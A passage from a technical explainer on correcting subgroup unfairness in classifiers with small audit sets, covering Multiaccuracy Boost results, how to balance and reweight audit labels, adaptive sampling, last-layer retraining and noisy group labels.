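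The data support this only weakly. The differences on PPB amount to a few images, and the autoencoder's lead on LFW+a depends on the doubtful 4.1%. With the recalculated 4.9%, it ties with the last layer and does slightly worse than the second-to-last, at 4.5%. The autoencoder still gave the lowest error for women on LFW+a, at 11.3% compared with 13.6% and 12.6%, but it gave the highest error for men. A client can conclude only that a code made without access to the classifier's internals did about as well as the classifier's own layers.

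### Income and disease

The remaining two tests used larger audit sets, which Kim and colleagues drew from the same population as the training data. Both tests used the baseline described in the first section, a new network for each group.

The income task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using Adult, a dataset of US census records from 1994. The audit set had 3,017 people and the test set 15,060. Kim and colleagues removed race and sex from the features.

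For the disease task, the researchers took 60 features of 40,000 real people from UK Biobank, a British health database, and simulated a disease. They used a different formula for each combination of sex and age group to determine who had it. The formula for older women was linear, and the one for younger men was a polynomial of degree six. They trained a neural network on 32,000 people without giving it anyone's sex or age, and used another 4,000 as the audit set, which leaves 4,000 for testing.

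| Task and group | Share of people | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income:** Black women | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Black men | 4.9% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| White women | 27.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| White men | 62.9% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| **Disease:** older women | 15.0% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |
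| Older men | 19.7% | 10.9% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Younger women | 24.6% | 24.9% | 22.7% | 29.3% |
| Younger men | 40.7% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |

The correction lowered the error of every group in both tasks. The income result is often not what people have in mind when they talk about fairness, though. The worst-served group was white men, who are also the majority, and they account for more than four-fifths of the reduction in errors. For Black women, the improvement from 4.8% to 4.5% is about two people out of 720. (The 2018 version of the paper swaps the shares of Black and white people in this dataset, which Kim and colleagues corrected in the 2019 version.)

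The disease result is closer to the intended use. Older women were the smallest group and had the highest error. If the test set was the remaining 4,000 people, it included about 600 older women, and the drop in their error from 36.8% to 26.5% is well beyond sampling error. The audit set would also have held about 600 older women, and the original network would have mislabelled about 220 of them, so the auditor again had a strong signal.

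The separate networks were a weak baseline in both tasks. The network for Black women had two hidden layers but was trained on only about 145 people from the audit set. The network for older women was trained on about 600 and had an error of 37.6%, even though the disease followed a linear formula. A plain logistic regression might well have done better.

### Would any extra boosting have helped as much?

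The income classifier had a lot of room for improvement. The University of Toronto's page *The Adult dataset* lists the errors of 16 standard methods from the mid-1990s, run with default settings. Thirteen had errors below 17%, and the best had 14.05%. A rule that uses a single feature had 19.54%, barely worse than the 19.3% of Kim and colleagues' neural network before the correction. After the correction, the network's error was 14.7%, which would have ranked fifth on the list.

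The older methods could use race and sex, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because the correction reached 14.7% without them. Kim and colleagues' training and audit sets also total 30,162 people, the same size as the dataset's standard training set without incomplete records. So the correction made a poorly trained model perform roughly as well as an ordinary method would have with the same labels. That is still useful to a client whose vendor won't retrain, but it is much weaker evidence that searching for underserved groups helped.

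Kim and colleagues doubt that poor training explains all of their gains. The disease task partly supports this, since they searched for good settings before training that network. The face classifier was also clearly not a bad model on data like its training data.

A better test would compare Multiaccuracy Boost with ordinary gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Kim and colleagues point out the similarity themselves. For the income task, the two are nearly the same algorithm. If z is the log-odds of a score f, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is

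∂ℓ/∂z = f − y,

which is the residual. Gradient boosting fits a tree h to this slope and subtracts a multiple of h from z, and Multiaccuracy Boost does the same whenever it updates the whole population. What it adds is the separate search above and below a score of 0.5, and a stopping rule that checks for multiaccuracy. To find out whether those additions matter, one could start ordinary boosting from the same network's scores and run it on the same 3,017 people. Kim and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

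Later work on related methods gives mixed hints about how Multiaccuracy Boost would compare with ordinary boosting. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) compared gradient boosting with an algorithm that also aims for calibrated predictions, training both from scratch to predict income from census data. With trees that split only once, the calibration algorithm had the lower squared error through a hundred rounds. With deeper trees, gradient boosting overtook it, and the calibration algorithm was more prone to overfitting. Kim and colleagues used trees up to five splits deep, so ordinary boosting might have matched or beaten their overall error.

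But lower overall error doesn't guarantee lower bias in each group. In a simulation, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) generated outcomes that depended on five continuous features and two yes-or-no features representing sex and ethnicity. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often predicted these outcomes more accurately than linear regression but didn't necessarily have less bias within the groups. If a linear regression fitted by least squares includes a feature for membership of a group, the residuals of that group's members add up to zero in the training data, whereas a random forest has no such constraint. So even if ordinary boosting had matched the 14.7%, it could have left more bias in some groups.

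In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked whether a practitioner should hold labels back for post-processing or train on all of them. They tested corrections that aim for multicalibration, and measured how far scores were from actual frequencies in the worst-served group rather than the share of wrong predictions. For simple neural networks on tables of personal records, post-processing made little or no difference on four of five datasets, but helped noticeably on the fifth, which covers mortgage applications. It also almost always helped models whose scores were poor to begin with, such as naive Bayes. This fits the suspicion that a weak starting model inflated the gain on Adult. The comparison matters less to a client who can't retrain the model.

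The closest later test of multiaccuracy itself found almost no benefit. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) predicted income and employment from census surveys of ten US states over four years, for a total of 80 tasks. They used a held-out quarter of the training data to learn one fixed adjustment to the scores of each listed group. They then averaged the percentage gain in accuracy, with positive and negative cases weighted equally, and the percentage reduction in the worst group's calibration error. This average ranged from −2.8% to +0.7%, depending on the task and the choice of groups.

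This isn't a replication of Kim and colleagues' results. A fixed adjustment per group is much cruder than a series of trees, and half of the combined score measures something that multiaccuracy isn't designed to improve. The held-back sets were also large, since the employment datasets averaged about 175,000 people each. Still, the result is a reason not to expect the gains on Adult to carry over to better-trained models.

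There appears to be no published replication of the 855-image test. mlr-org, a group that develops machine-learning tools for the R programming language, distributes an implementation of the method called mcboost. According to its documentation, this kind of correction works best when the data and labels are unbiased and only the model is biased. An auditor counts every disagreement with a label as the classifier's mistake, even if the label is wrong. Kim and colleagues had to correct the sex and race labels in LFW+a before they could use the dataset.

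## Balanced and representative audit sets

A client often has a fixed budget for labels but some choice over whose cases to label. A representative audit set is a random sample of the people the classifier serves. A balanced audit set contains similar numbers of people from every group, whatever each group's share of the population.

In a representative set of 855 labels, a group that makes up 2.1% of the population gets about 18. If the set is balanced so that the group makes up 21.4% of it, the group gets about 183. If the classifier is wrong for 20% of the group, the standard error of the group's estimated error rate falls from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. A random sample would need about 8,700 labels to include 183 members of the group.

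Balancing also strengthens guarantees that weight a group's error by its share of the data. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies how to learn one predictor that does nearly as well in every group as the best available rule for that group. This takes about (d_G + d_H)/ε² labels, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the rules, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. But ε limits a group's excess error multiplied by its share, so with ε = 0.01 the excess can reach 48 percentage points in a group that makes up 2.1% of the data, compared with 4.7 points in a group that makes up 21.4%.

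Kim and colleagues let the audit set come from either the true population or an "aspirational" one with more people from groups that have suffered discrimination. Under their do-no-harm bound, raising a group's share from 2.1% to 21.4% cuts the number of labels required by a factor of about 10,000.

### How to divide the labels

The best division depends on what the client wants to measure. For an error rate p, let σ = √(p(1 − p)). The last column gives the division between a group with 10% error, which makes up 95% of the population, and a group with 20% error, which makes up 5%:

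| Aim | Labels in proportion to | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest variance of the gap | σ | 43% and 57% |
| Smallest variance for the worst-measured group | σ² | 36% and 64% |
| Smallest variance of overall error | population share × σ | 93% and 7% |

For the first two aims, equal numbers are optimal only if the groups have the same σ, but they are rarely a bad choice. *When and How to Pilot*, a paper on experimental design, gives the cost of an equal split when estimating a difference. According to *When and How to Pilot* (2026), the variance is larger than the minimum by a factor of

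2(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (σ₁ + σ₂)²,

which never exceeds 2. For error rates of 1% and 30% it is 1.41.

Labelling equal numbers of examples from each group works less well for comparing true positive rates when one group has few positive cases. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but half of one group and a tenth of the other have a positive label. Giving the second group 69% of the labels minimizes the variance of the estimated gap, while giving it 83% measures both rates equally precisely.

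The client doesn't know σ in advance. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating it from training data, earlier audits or a small pilot, but a pilot estimate can be misleading. If a group's true error rate is 10%, a pilot with 20 labels from that group will find no errors about 12% of the time. The estimated σ is then zero and the group gets no further labels under the formula, so the client should set a minimum number of labels for every group.

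Learning a correction is a different task from measuring a rate, because labels from one group can help another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's loss after training as

σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of labels from the group, n is the total, and the other quantities are constants fitted to data (σ_g here isn't a standard deviation). The lowest loss for the whole population comes from dividing labels in proportion to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's population share. With p = 1 and equal σ_g, a group of 5% should get 19% of the labels. So even a client who cares only about overall accuracy should usually oversample small groups somewhat.

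Rolf and colleagues also used a pilot sample to choose the division. They fitted the curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then chose the mix of a new training set to minimize the worse genre's predicted loss. On average, this worked better than using equal numbers or population shares. But when they repeated the process with ten different pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 5,000 reviews ranged from 0.02% to 4%. Equal numbers were evidently far from optimal, but even 5,000 pilot labels gave only a rough estimate of the optimum.

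### Balance by group, by label or by cell

"Balanced" can mean several things. In the first section's example of 1,000 labels, a group of 5% and a positive label for 20% of every group, the options are:

| Audit set | Small group, positive | Small group, negative | Others, positive | Others, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 10 | 40 | 190 | 760 |
| Balanced by group | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
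| Balanced by label | 25 | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| Balanced by cell | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Balancing by cell is best for equalized odds. Balancing by label leaves the small group with only 50 people.

Every version gives unbiased true and false positive rates for each group if the client samples randomly within cells. A group's error rate also depends on its mix of labels. If 20% of a group's labels are positive, its true positive rate is 70% and its false positive rate is 10%, then its error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. In a set balanced by cell, the raw error rate would be 20%.

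Balancing by label also requires knowing the labels before choosing the cases. A bank already knows them for past loans, but a client who pays people to label photographs has to choose the photographs first. That client can instead oversample cases with high scores, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and weights the case by the inverse of that chance.

In the 855-image test, balancing by group came close to balancing by cell because the classifier predicted sex, so each combination of sex and skin tone had only one true label.

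### Reweighting the results

A balanced audit set does not match the population the classifier serves, so its raw overall error is misleading. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and half of the audit set, and the classifier is wrong for 30% of the group and 10% of everyone else. The raw error is 20%, but the population's error is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%. The client can get the population's error by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the audit set, which is 0.1 for the small group and 1.9 for everyone else.

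Rolf and colleagues note that such weights remove the bias but can add a lot of variance when a group is much rarer in the sample than in the population. Here, 855 balanced labels give an estimate of overall error with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for a random sample of the same size. About 510 random labels would give an equally precise estimate.

The choice of audit set also affects the objective of a correction. If a correction lowers the small group's error by 10 points and raises everyone else's by 1, average error falls by 4.5 points in the balanced set but rises by about 0.5 in the population. A client might accept that trade, but should calculate both averages first.

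Balancing by label or cell creates a further problem for scores. Suppose half of the audit set has a positive label but only 5% of the population does. Scores fitted to the audit set will be much too high for the population. If positive cases in the audit set resemble positive cases in the population, and likewise for negative cases, the repair is a fixed shift:

log-odds in use = log-odds in audit set + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(a/(1 − a)),

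where π is the share of positives in the population and a is their share in the audit set. Here the shift is ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(1), or about −2.9. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.05, 0.8 becomes 0.17, and 0.95 becomes 0.5. Without the shift, a threshold of 0.5 would give a positive label to anyone whose real chance was above 5%.

Correction can also go wrong in the opposite direction. If the vendor's scores are already right for the population, they will look far too low on an audit set that is half positive. Multiaccuracy Boost could then raise everyone's odds by a factor of up to about 19 to fix a bias that the client introduced by balancing the set. Weighting positive examples by 0.1 and negative ones by 1.9 avoids this.

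The shift is only as accurate as the estimated base rate. If the 5% comes from 10 positives in 200 random labels, the 95% interval is 2.7% to 9.0%, so the shift could be between −3.6 and −2.3. A score of 0.95 on the balanced scale would then be corrected to between 0.35 and 0.65. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in log-odds stays the same size when the base rate changes, although the resulting error in probability may grow or shrink. Groups with different base rates also need different shifts after balancing by cell, such as −2.9 for a group with 5% positives and −1.4 for one with 20%.

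The formula can also fail if the client has done more than sample the data. SMOTE, a popular method, balances labels by creating artificial cases between real ones. When *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the fixed shift to models trained this way, the average gap between scores and actual frequencies rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Refitting the scores on held-out data reduced it to 0.026. But Phelps and Lizotte (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against automatically refitting with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, when part of the larger class has been discarded.

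### Spending each label on the worst-served group

Instead of fixing the division in advance, a client can let early results guide later labelling. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, aim to minimize the loss of the worst-served group. Their basic algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Measure each group's loss on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw a fresh labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
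3. Use it to adjust the model slightly.

The final model averages the parameters from all rounds. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, the expected loss of the worst-served group is at most

best achievable value + WL/√T + 2R,

where T is the number of rounds, W limits how far the parameters can move, L limits how steep the loss is, and R limits the error in the comparison set's estimates. R shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's comparison sample. Adaptive sampling therefore doesn't remove the need for enough labels from the smallest group. The convexity condition holds for a correction that adds a weighted sum of features to the vendor's log-odds, but not for boosted trees.

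For k groups and a shared classifier from a class of VC dimension d, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) shows that about (d + k)/ε² labels are enough to come within ε of the best worst-group error, if the client can adapt by using earlier results to choose which group to sample next. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives the best known figure without adapting as about dk/ε². With d = 10 and k = 4, the totals are 14/ε² with adapting and 40/ε² without, ignoring constants and logarithms. A client who can't adapt has to collect enough labels from every group because any of them could be the hard one.

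Labelling in many small rounds is slow, but a few rounds can achieve part of the reduction in labels. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that three rounds reduce the main term from dk to d√k if some classifier in the class makes no errors. Without that assumption, their method needs about √k rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to reach the optimum.

An algorithm that always samples the group that looks worst can neglect a group whose early labels understate its error. For example, a group with 30% error will show three or fewer errors in its first 20 labels about 11% of the time. If another group's error stays near 20%, the algorithm may not return to the first group. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, saw this kind of failure in simulations, where purely greedy sampling often settled on the wrong mix of groups. Their method adds a margin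 for uncertainty to each group's measured loss, forces a minimum number of draws from every group, and draws examples in pairs, one for training and one for measuring.

The gains from adaptive sampling varied on real data. In a face dataset divided by ethnicity, the worst group's accuracy was 94.6% with adaptive sampling, 93.3% with natural proportions and 91.9% with equal numbers. On census income data, the three methods finished within half a point of one another, although adaptive sampling was well ahead of equal numbers when there were few labels. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

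Labels can also be wasted on a group whose accuracy cannot improve. In the income data, white men had the lowest accuracy, but logistic regression could reach only about 80.5% for them, so further labels from that group did not help. Shekhar and colleagues tried a version of the method that favours groups whose accuracy is still improving. In a simulation with two groups, one of which could not improve, this version raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points without lowering the first group's.

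Abernethy and colleagues found that the worst group's loss fell but other groups' losses typically rose, which the min-max objective permits. Their main test on new people used 101,766 hospital records, with a third of them used to compare groups. None of these experiments corrected a finished classifier with a few hundred labels, so the size of the benefit in that setting is a guess.

### Borrowing labels from elsewhere

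A client with too few cases might add labelled cases from another organisation. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and tested on 400 from the first.

Adding training data did not reliably improve accuracy for every subgroup. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised overall accuracy and accuracy for white and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "other" ethnic category. Accuracy fell for some groups even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. With logistic regression and boosted trees, the change in a group's accuracy had no significant relationship with the change in its share of the training data, the number of its members added, or the similarity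 of the two hospitals' patients. With a recurrent neural network, all three predicted improvement, but only for Black patients.

A better predictor was whether the added data brought the share of positive predictions in a group closer to its share of positive labels. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that labels 30% of a group positive when only 10% are positive must be wrong for at least 20% of the group. But it suggests checking base rates before borrowing labels.

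Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models with 200 further labels. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best and worst choice of added hospital:

| | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, not recalibrated | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst, not recalibrated | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
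| Worst, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining data selection with recalibration generally works best and improves the worst outcomes. Their table supports the claim about worst outcomes only for white patients, likely because the 200 labels included very few people from the other groups. At nine of the 12 hospitals, the "other" category made up 5% of patients or less, which is at most about ten people in 200 labels and 20 in a test set of 400. With so few people in the test set, the absence of clear relationships may partly reflect noise, and the "best" results are probably due in part to luck.

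### Audit sets that differ from real use

An audit set can have the right number of people from every group and still omit conditions in which the classifier fails. The parliamentarians in the 855 portraits mostly face the camera in good light. A classifier might fail on dark-skinned women mainly in dim phone pictures, and an audit set without such pictures wouldn't reveal that. Reweighting the set wouldn't help, because it has no dim pictures to weight more heavily.

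The auditor can also learn patterns specific to the audit set. Buolamwini and Gebru collected their portraits from three African and three European parliaments. If the parliaments used different backgrounds or lighting, a correction could partly rely on those instead of skin tone, and it would work less well on photos of the same people taken elsewhere. Singh and colleagues advise stating an audit's conclusions only for the population it sampled.

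Balancing data by imaging conditions can matter more than balancing it by demographics. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted two large chest X-ray models to a new task while varying the mix of examples. Balancing by sex or race made little difference, but balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Their explanation is that the mix matters when a network represents two groups differently even among cases with the same label. They prove that if the representations are nearly the same, changing the mix used to retrain the last layer can't change a group's accuracy much beyond any change in overall accuracy. In their tests, imaging differences usually separated the representations more than demographic differences did.

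Covering more conditions leaves fewer labels for each. With four groups and two kinds of photograph, 855 labels come to about 107 per combination. A client with too few labels to cover both kinds can still fit the correction on the convenient portraits, but should draw the test set from the pictures its own customers send.

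## Retraining the last layers or adding a small module

A client who can modify the model can also retrain its last layer. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a score with a weighted sum. Last-layer retraining keeps the features fixed and refits only the weights in that sum on a small labelled set. This isn't strictly post-processing, because it changes the model, but it uses a small audit set for the same purpose. A two-layer version made slightly fewer errors than Multiaccuracy Boost on the 855 faces.

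Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson introduced the standard form, deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take labelled examples that the network hasn't seen. Keep everyone in the smallest cell and randomly discard people from the other cells until all are the same size.
3. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
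4. Repeat with other random selections and average the results.

### Why refitting one layer can be enough

Suppose a network that separates waterbirds from landbirds has two features. Shape is +1 for a bird that looks like a waterbird and −1 otherwise, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. Most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, so the network learns

score = shape + 2 × background

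and calls a bird a waterbird if its score is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. In a balanced set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background predicts nothing. Refitting reduces its weight to about zero, and the new score is right for every combination. The network already had the information it needed but gave it too little weight.

Refitting the last layer couldn't help if the network had no shape feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, expect the method to do badly when the training data contain no waterbirds on land, since training then does little to make the network learn shape. They also saw signs that a network trained on ordinary data can lack the features it needs. When they tuned the last layer on comments that a toxicity classifier had got wrong, it still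 got only 0.4% of those comments right. They conclude that no last layer could fit these comments without new features. A client can run the same check. If the refitted layer fails on the examples used to fit it, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

Refitting only the last layer of ResNet-50, a common image network with about 25 million parameters, still means setting about 2,000 weights for a two-class decision. A few hundred examples may be enough to do this if most of the features carry almost no information. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) looked for the directions in which a network's features vary most. Three directions accounted for 99% of the variation in a network that recognises straight hair in celebrity photographs, and two were enough to reach that level in a network that separates aeroplanes from trucks.

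They also worked out how heavily to weight the rarer class when the retraining set is small. If π is the rarer class's share, r = (1 − π)/π, and δ is the number of effective features divided by the number of examples, the best weight is

r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ).

The usual weight is r alone, which is 3.8 for straight hair because its share is 21%. With three effective features, the formula also gives 3.8 for 1,000 examples, but it gives 5.3 for 20. In the paper's tests with 20 examples, the heavier weight gave a much lower error for the worse-served class. The formula works only if δ is below 2π, which means that the number of examples from the rarer class must exceed half the number of effective features. Two such examples are enough for three effective features, but all 512 features in the network would require 257.

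The theory assumes that each class's features follow a bell curve with the same spread. Its minimum is the number of examples needed to balance the two error rates, which could both still be high. The count of effective features may also be too low for subgroup correction, because a feature that matters only for a small group adds little to the total variation.

### How many examples the smallest cell needs

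LaBonte and colleagues used four standard datasets. In each, a misleading attribute tends to go with one of the labels:

- Waterbirds: the type of bird, with the background as the attribute.
- CelebA: whether a celebrity is blond, with sex as the attribute.
- CivilComments: whether an online comment is toxic, with any mention of an identity such as race or religion as the attribute.
- MultiNLI: whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, with negation words as the attribute.

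Each "group" in this research is a cell that combines the attribute with the true label, such as "blond men". Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell.

CelebA gives the clearest picture of how many examples the smallest cell needs. Blond men make up 0.9% of its training images, and ordinary training classified only 44.1% of them correctly. LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on 368 images, with 92 from each cell. They then replaced some of the blond men with blond women, keeping the total at 368:

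| Blond men in the retraining set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 2 | 61.1% |
| About 12 | 72.0% |
| 23 | 78.2% |
| 46 | 83.7% |
| 92 | 88.7% |

Retraining with 23 blond men gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 92 gave. Much of the gain at the top of the table can't come from the blond men, since there are only two of them. Half of the people in the retraining set were blond, compared with 15% in the training data, and that alone made the classifier more likely to label anyone blond.

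Retraining on too few examples can also increase subgroup error. On Waterbirds, when the retraining set contained almost no examples from the worst-performing groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.4% to 53.5%.

These percentages are less precise than they look because the CelebA test set has only 180 blond men. An accuracy of 84% on that group has a standard error of 2.7 points. Averaging over three training runs, as LaBonte and colleagues did, doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because all three runs are tested on the same 180 men.

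### Retraining without group labels

Deep feature reweighting requires knowing which cell each example belongs to. To avoid needing the attribute, LaBonte and colleagues tried balancing only the true labels, so that blond and non-blond people counted equally whatever their sex. They also developed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which picks a small number of informative examples and adjusts the existing last layer on those instead of fitting a new one.

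The most successful version of SELF compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training, and selects the examples where the two disagree most for labelling. In the bird example, suppose the early copy used 1.5 × shape + 1.5 × background. Both versions give a waterbird on water a score of 3, but for a waterbird on land the early copy gives 0 and the finished network gives −1. The two differ only where shape and background conflict, so selecting by disagreement finds examples from the rare cells without background labels. Another version of SELF compares the network with itself after dropout, which randomly switches off some of its features.

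The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, labels balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New last layer, labels balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
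| SELF, early-copy disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF improves on label-balanced retraining by up to 12 points. The dropout version achieved this on CelebA, reaching 85.7%, and the early-copy version gained 10.2 points there. But SELF with randomly chosen examples gained 6.5 points, so more than half of the improvement may come from adjusting the old layer gently on a small set rather than from choosing the examples well. The early-copy and random versions differ by about seven of the 180 blond men. The choice of examples seems to matter more on MultiNLI, but it didn't help on CivilComments.

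They also say that SELF needs as few as 20 labels. They tried 20, 100 and 500 labels, drawn from pools of 600 to 41,231 examples. Accuracy generally rose with the number of labels, except on MultiNLI, so 20 labels probably weren't enough for most of the results in the table. The original network had also learned from a fully labelled training set.

SELF also uses some group labels. LaBonte and colleagues tried 27 combinations of sample size, learning rate and early copy, and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set with group labels. Performance held up when they cut this set to 1% of its size, which left 6 examples for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. A random sample of 99 CelebA images would include about one blond man. That is far too few to rank 27 settings, so most of the settings must work about equally well.

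### A free lunch that wasn't

LaBonte and colleagues held back 5% of the training data and refitted the last layer on it with balanced labels. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 60.2% to 80.7%, even though the 5% had the same mix of groups as the rest and they collected no new labels. They called this gain a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

Two of them, working with new co-authors, varied the balance of the training set and the retraining set separately in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the retraining set was more balanced than the training set. When the two sets were equally imbalanced and no other adjustment was made, it did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes worse.

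They attribute much of the earlier gain to weak original networks. Those networks were trained on repeated examples of the rarer label to balance the classes, which lowers worst-group accuracy during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a single layer doesn't cause the same damage, so it repaired the networks. On CelebA, discarding examples of the common label before training gave about the same accuracy as refitting the layer. On Waterbirds, the images used for the earlier retraining came from a validation set whose backgrounds were already balanced.

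This mostly helps a client, because balancing a small retraining set takes much less work than balancing all of the training data. But an unbalanced sample won't fix a gap, even if its examples are new to the network. Hill and colleagues also note that nobody has a good theoretical explanation of why networks learn the useful features.

### Wrong group labels

Group labels often contain mistakes, and balancing the groups magnifies their effect. In a set of 480 blond women and 20 blond men, annotators who recorded the wrong sex for 10% of each group would label 18 men correctly but also label 48 women as men. Only 27% of the 66 people labelled "blond men" would be men, so a set of blond people balanced by these labels would still be mostly women. Even with 5% errors, only 44% of those labelled "blond men" would be men.

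Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove for a simplified model that the benefit of balancing groups shrinks steadily as errors in the group labels increase, and disappears when half of the labels are wrong. They compared balancing with a method that ignores group labels. It fits a heavily penalized linear model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as the minority, and gives them extra weight in a second fit. When the group labels were correct, using this method instead of balancing usually reduced accuracy only slightly. When 10% of them were wrong, it beat balancing on CelebA and MultiNLI. Label errors made little difference on Waterbirds, where the retraining set was already balanced. All of these tests used a separate set without label errors to choose the settings.

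The same experiments support weighting small cells more heavily rather than discarding people from large ones. Discarding gave more variable results on almost every dataset, because it leaves less data and the outcome depends on who remains. The theory in *Thumb on the Scale* also predicts that discarding leads to higher error when labels are scarce.

A client with some reliable group labels and a larger, messier dataset can combine the two. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use the group-labelled examples only to decide how much weight to give other examples, and fit the last layer to those. They estimate how giving each of these other examples slightly more weight would change the loss of the worst-served groups in the labelled set, adjust the weights and repeat. This gave an average worst-group accuracy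 of 82.5% on the four datasets, compared with 81.5% for deep feature reweighting. Their method did better on MultiNLI and CivilComments, slightly worse on CelebA and equally well on Waterbirds.

The larger advantage is tolerance of bad data. When Qiao and colleagues assigned the wrong class label to up to 40% of the reweighted examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because mislabelled minority examples ended up with weights near zero. They kept the group-labelled set clean, and they advise spending a limited budget on its quality. That set was still large for CelebA, where they used the standard validation set of almost 20,000 images, half to guide the weights and half to choose the settings. Using the same half for both led to overfitting.

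### A small module that stays close to the original

FRAPPÉ, the additive correction that Ţifrea and colleagues proposed, doesn't require opening the model. The client trains the correction T, a small separate module, to minimize

average distance between f_base(x) + T(x) and f_base(x) + λ × unfairness of f_base + T.

Here λ sets how much accuracy the client will give up for fairness. The first term requires only people's features and the vendor's scores, so a bank could compute it on thousands of applicants whose outcomes and groups it doesn't know. Only the unfairness penalty requires group labels, and if it concerns error rates, it also requires those people's outcomes. Once trained, the module requires a person's features but not their group.

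On the Adult income data, Ţifrea and colleagues tested how few group labels this takes, using a penalty on the difference between men's and women's false positive rates. They kept group labels for only 0.1% of the training data. The standard training set has about 30,000 complete records, so that would be about 30 people, around ten of them women.

They compared the module with fairness-penalized training, which puts the same penalty into the training of the whole network. The penalized network soon had no gap between men and women among the few people with group labels, but it overfit to them, and its gap on the test set kept growing as training continued. Stopping training early limited this growth but made the network worse at predicting income. The result was hardly better than changing a random share of the original predictions to the favourable outcome. The separate module kept both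 the error and the gap low, even without early stopping.

The module did better when both methods had the same 30 people. Ţifrea and colleagues attribute this to separate training, which lets the client control how closely to fit the income labels and the penalty, whereas a single network has to fit the labels closely without fitting the penalty too closely. Flexibility probably matters too, because a network with three hidden layers can change its scores for 30 people and almost nobody else more easily than a module with one hidden layer can. Counting parameters wouldn't have predicted this result, since a module with 64 hidden units would have almost 900 weights even with only a dozen input features.

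The experiment also supports a narrower claim than "30 labels are enough", because only group labels were scarce and the original network was trained on everyone's income. The charts show the gap and the overall error, but not each sex's false positive rate, so the module may have narrowed the gap partly by predicting fewer high incomes for everyone. With group labels for only about ten women, a bank couldn't confirm that the correction had worked.

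### What each method requires

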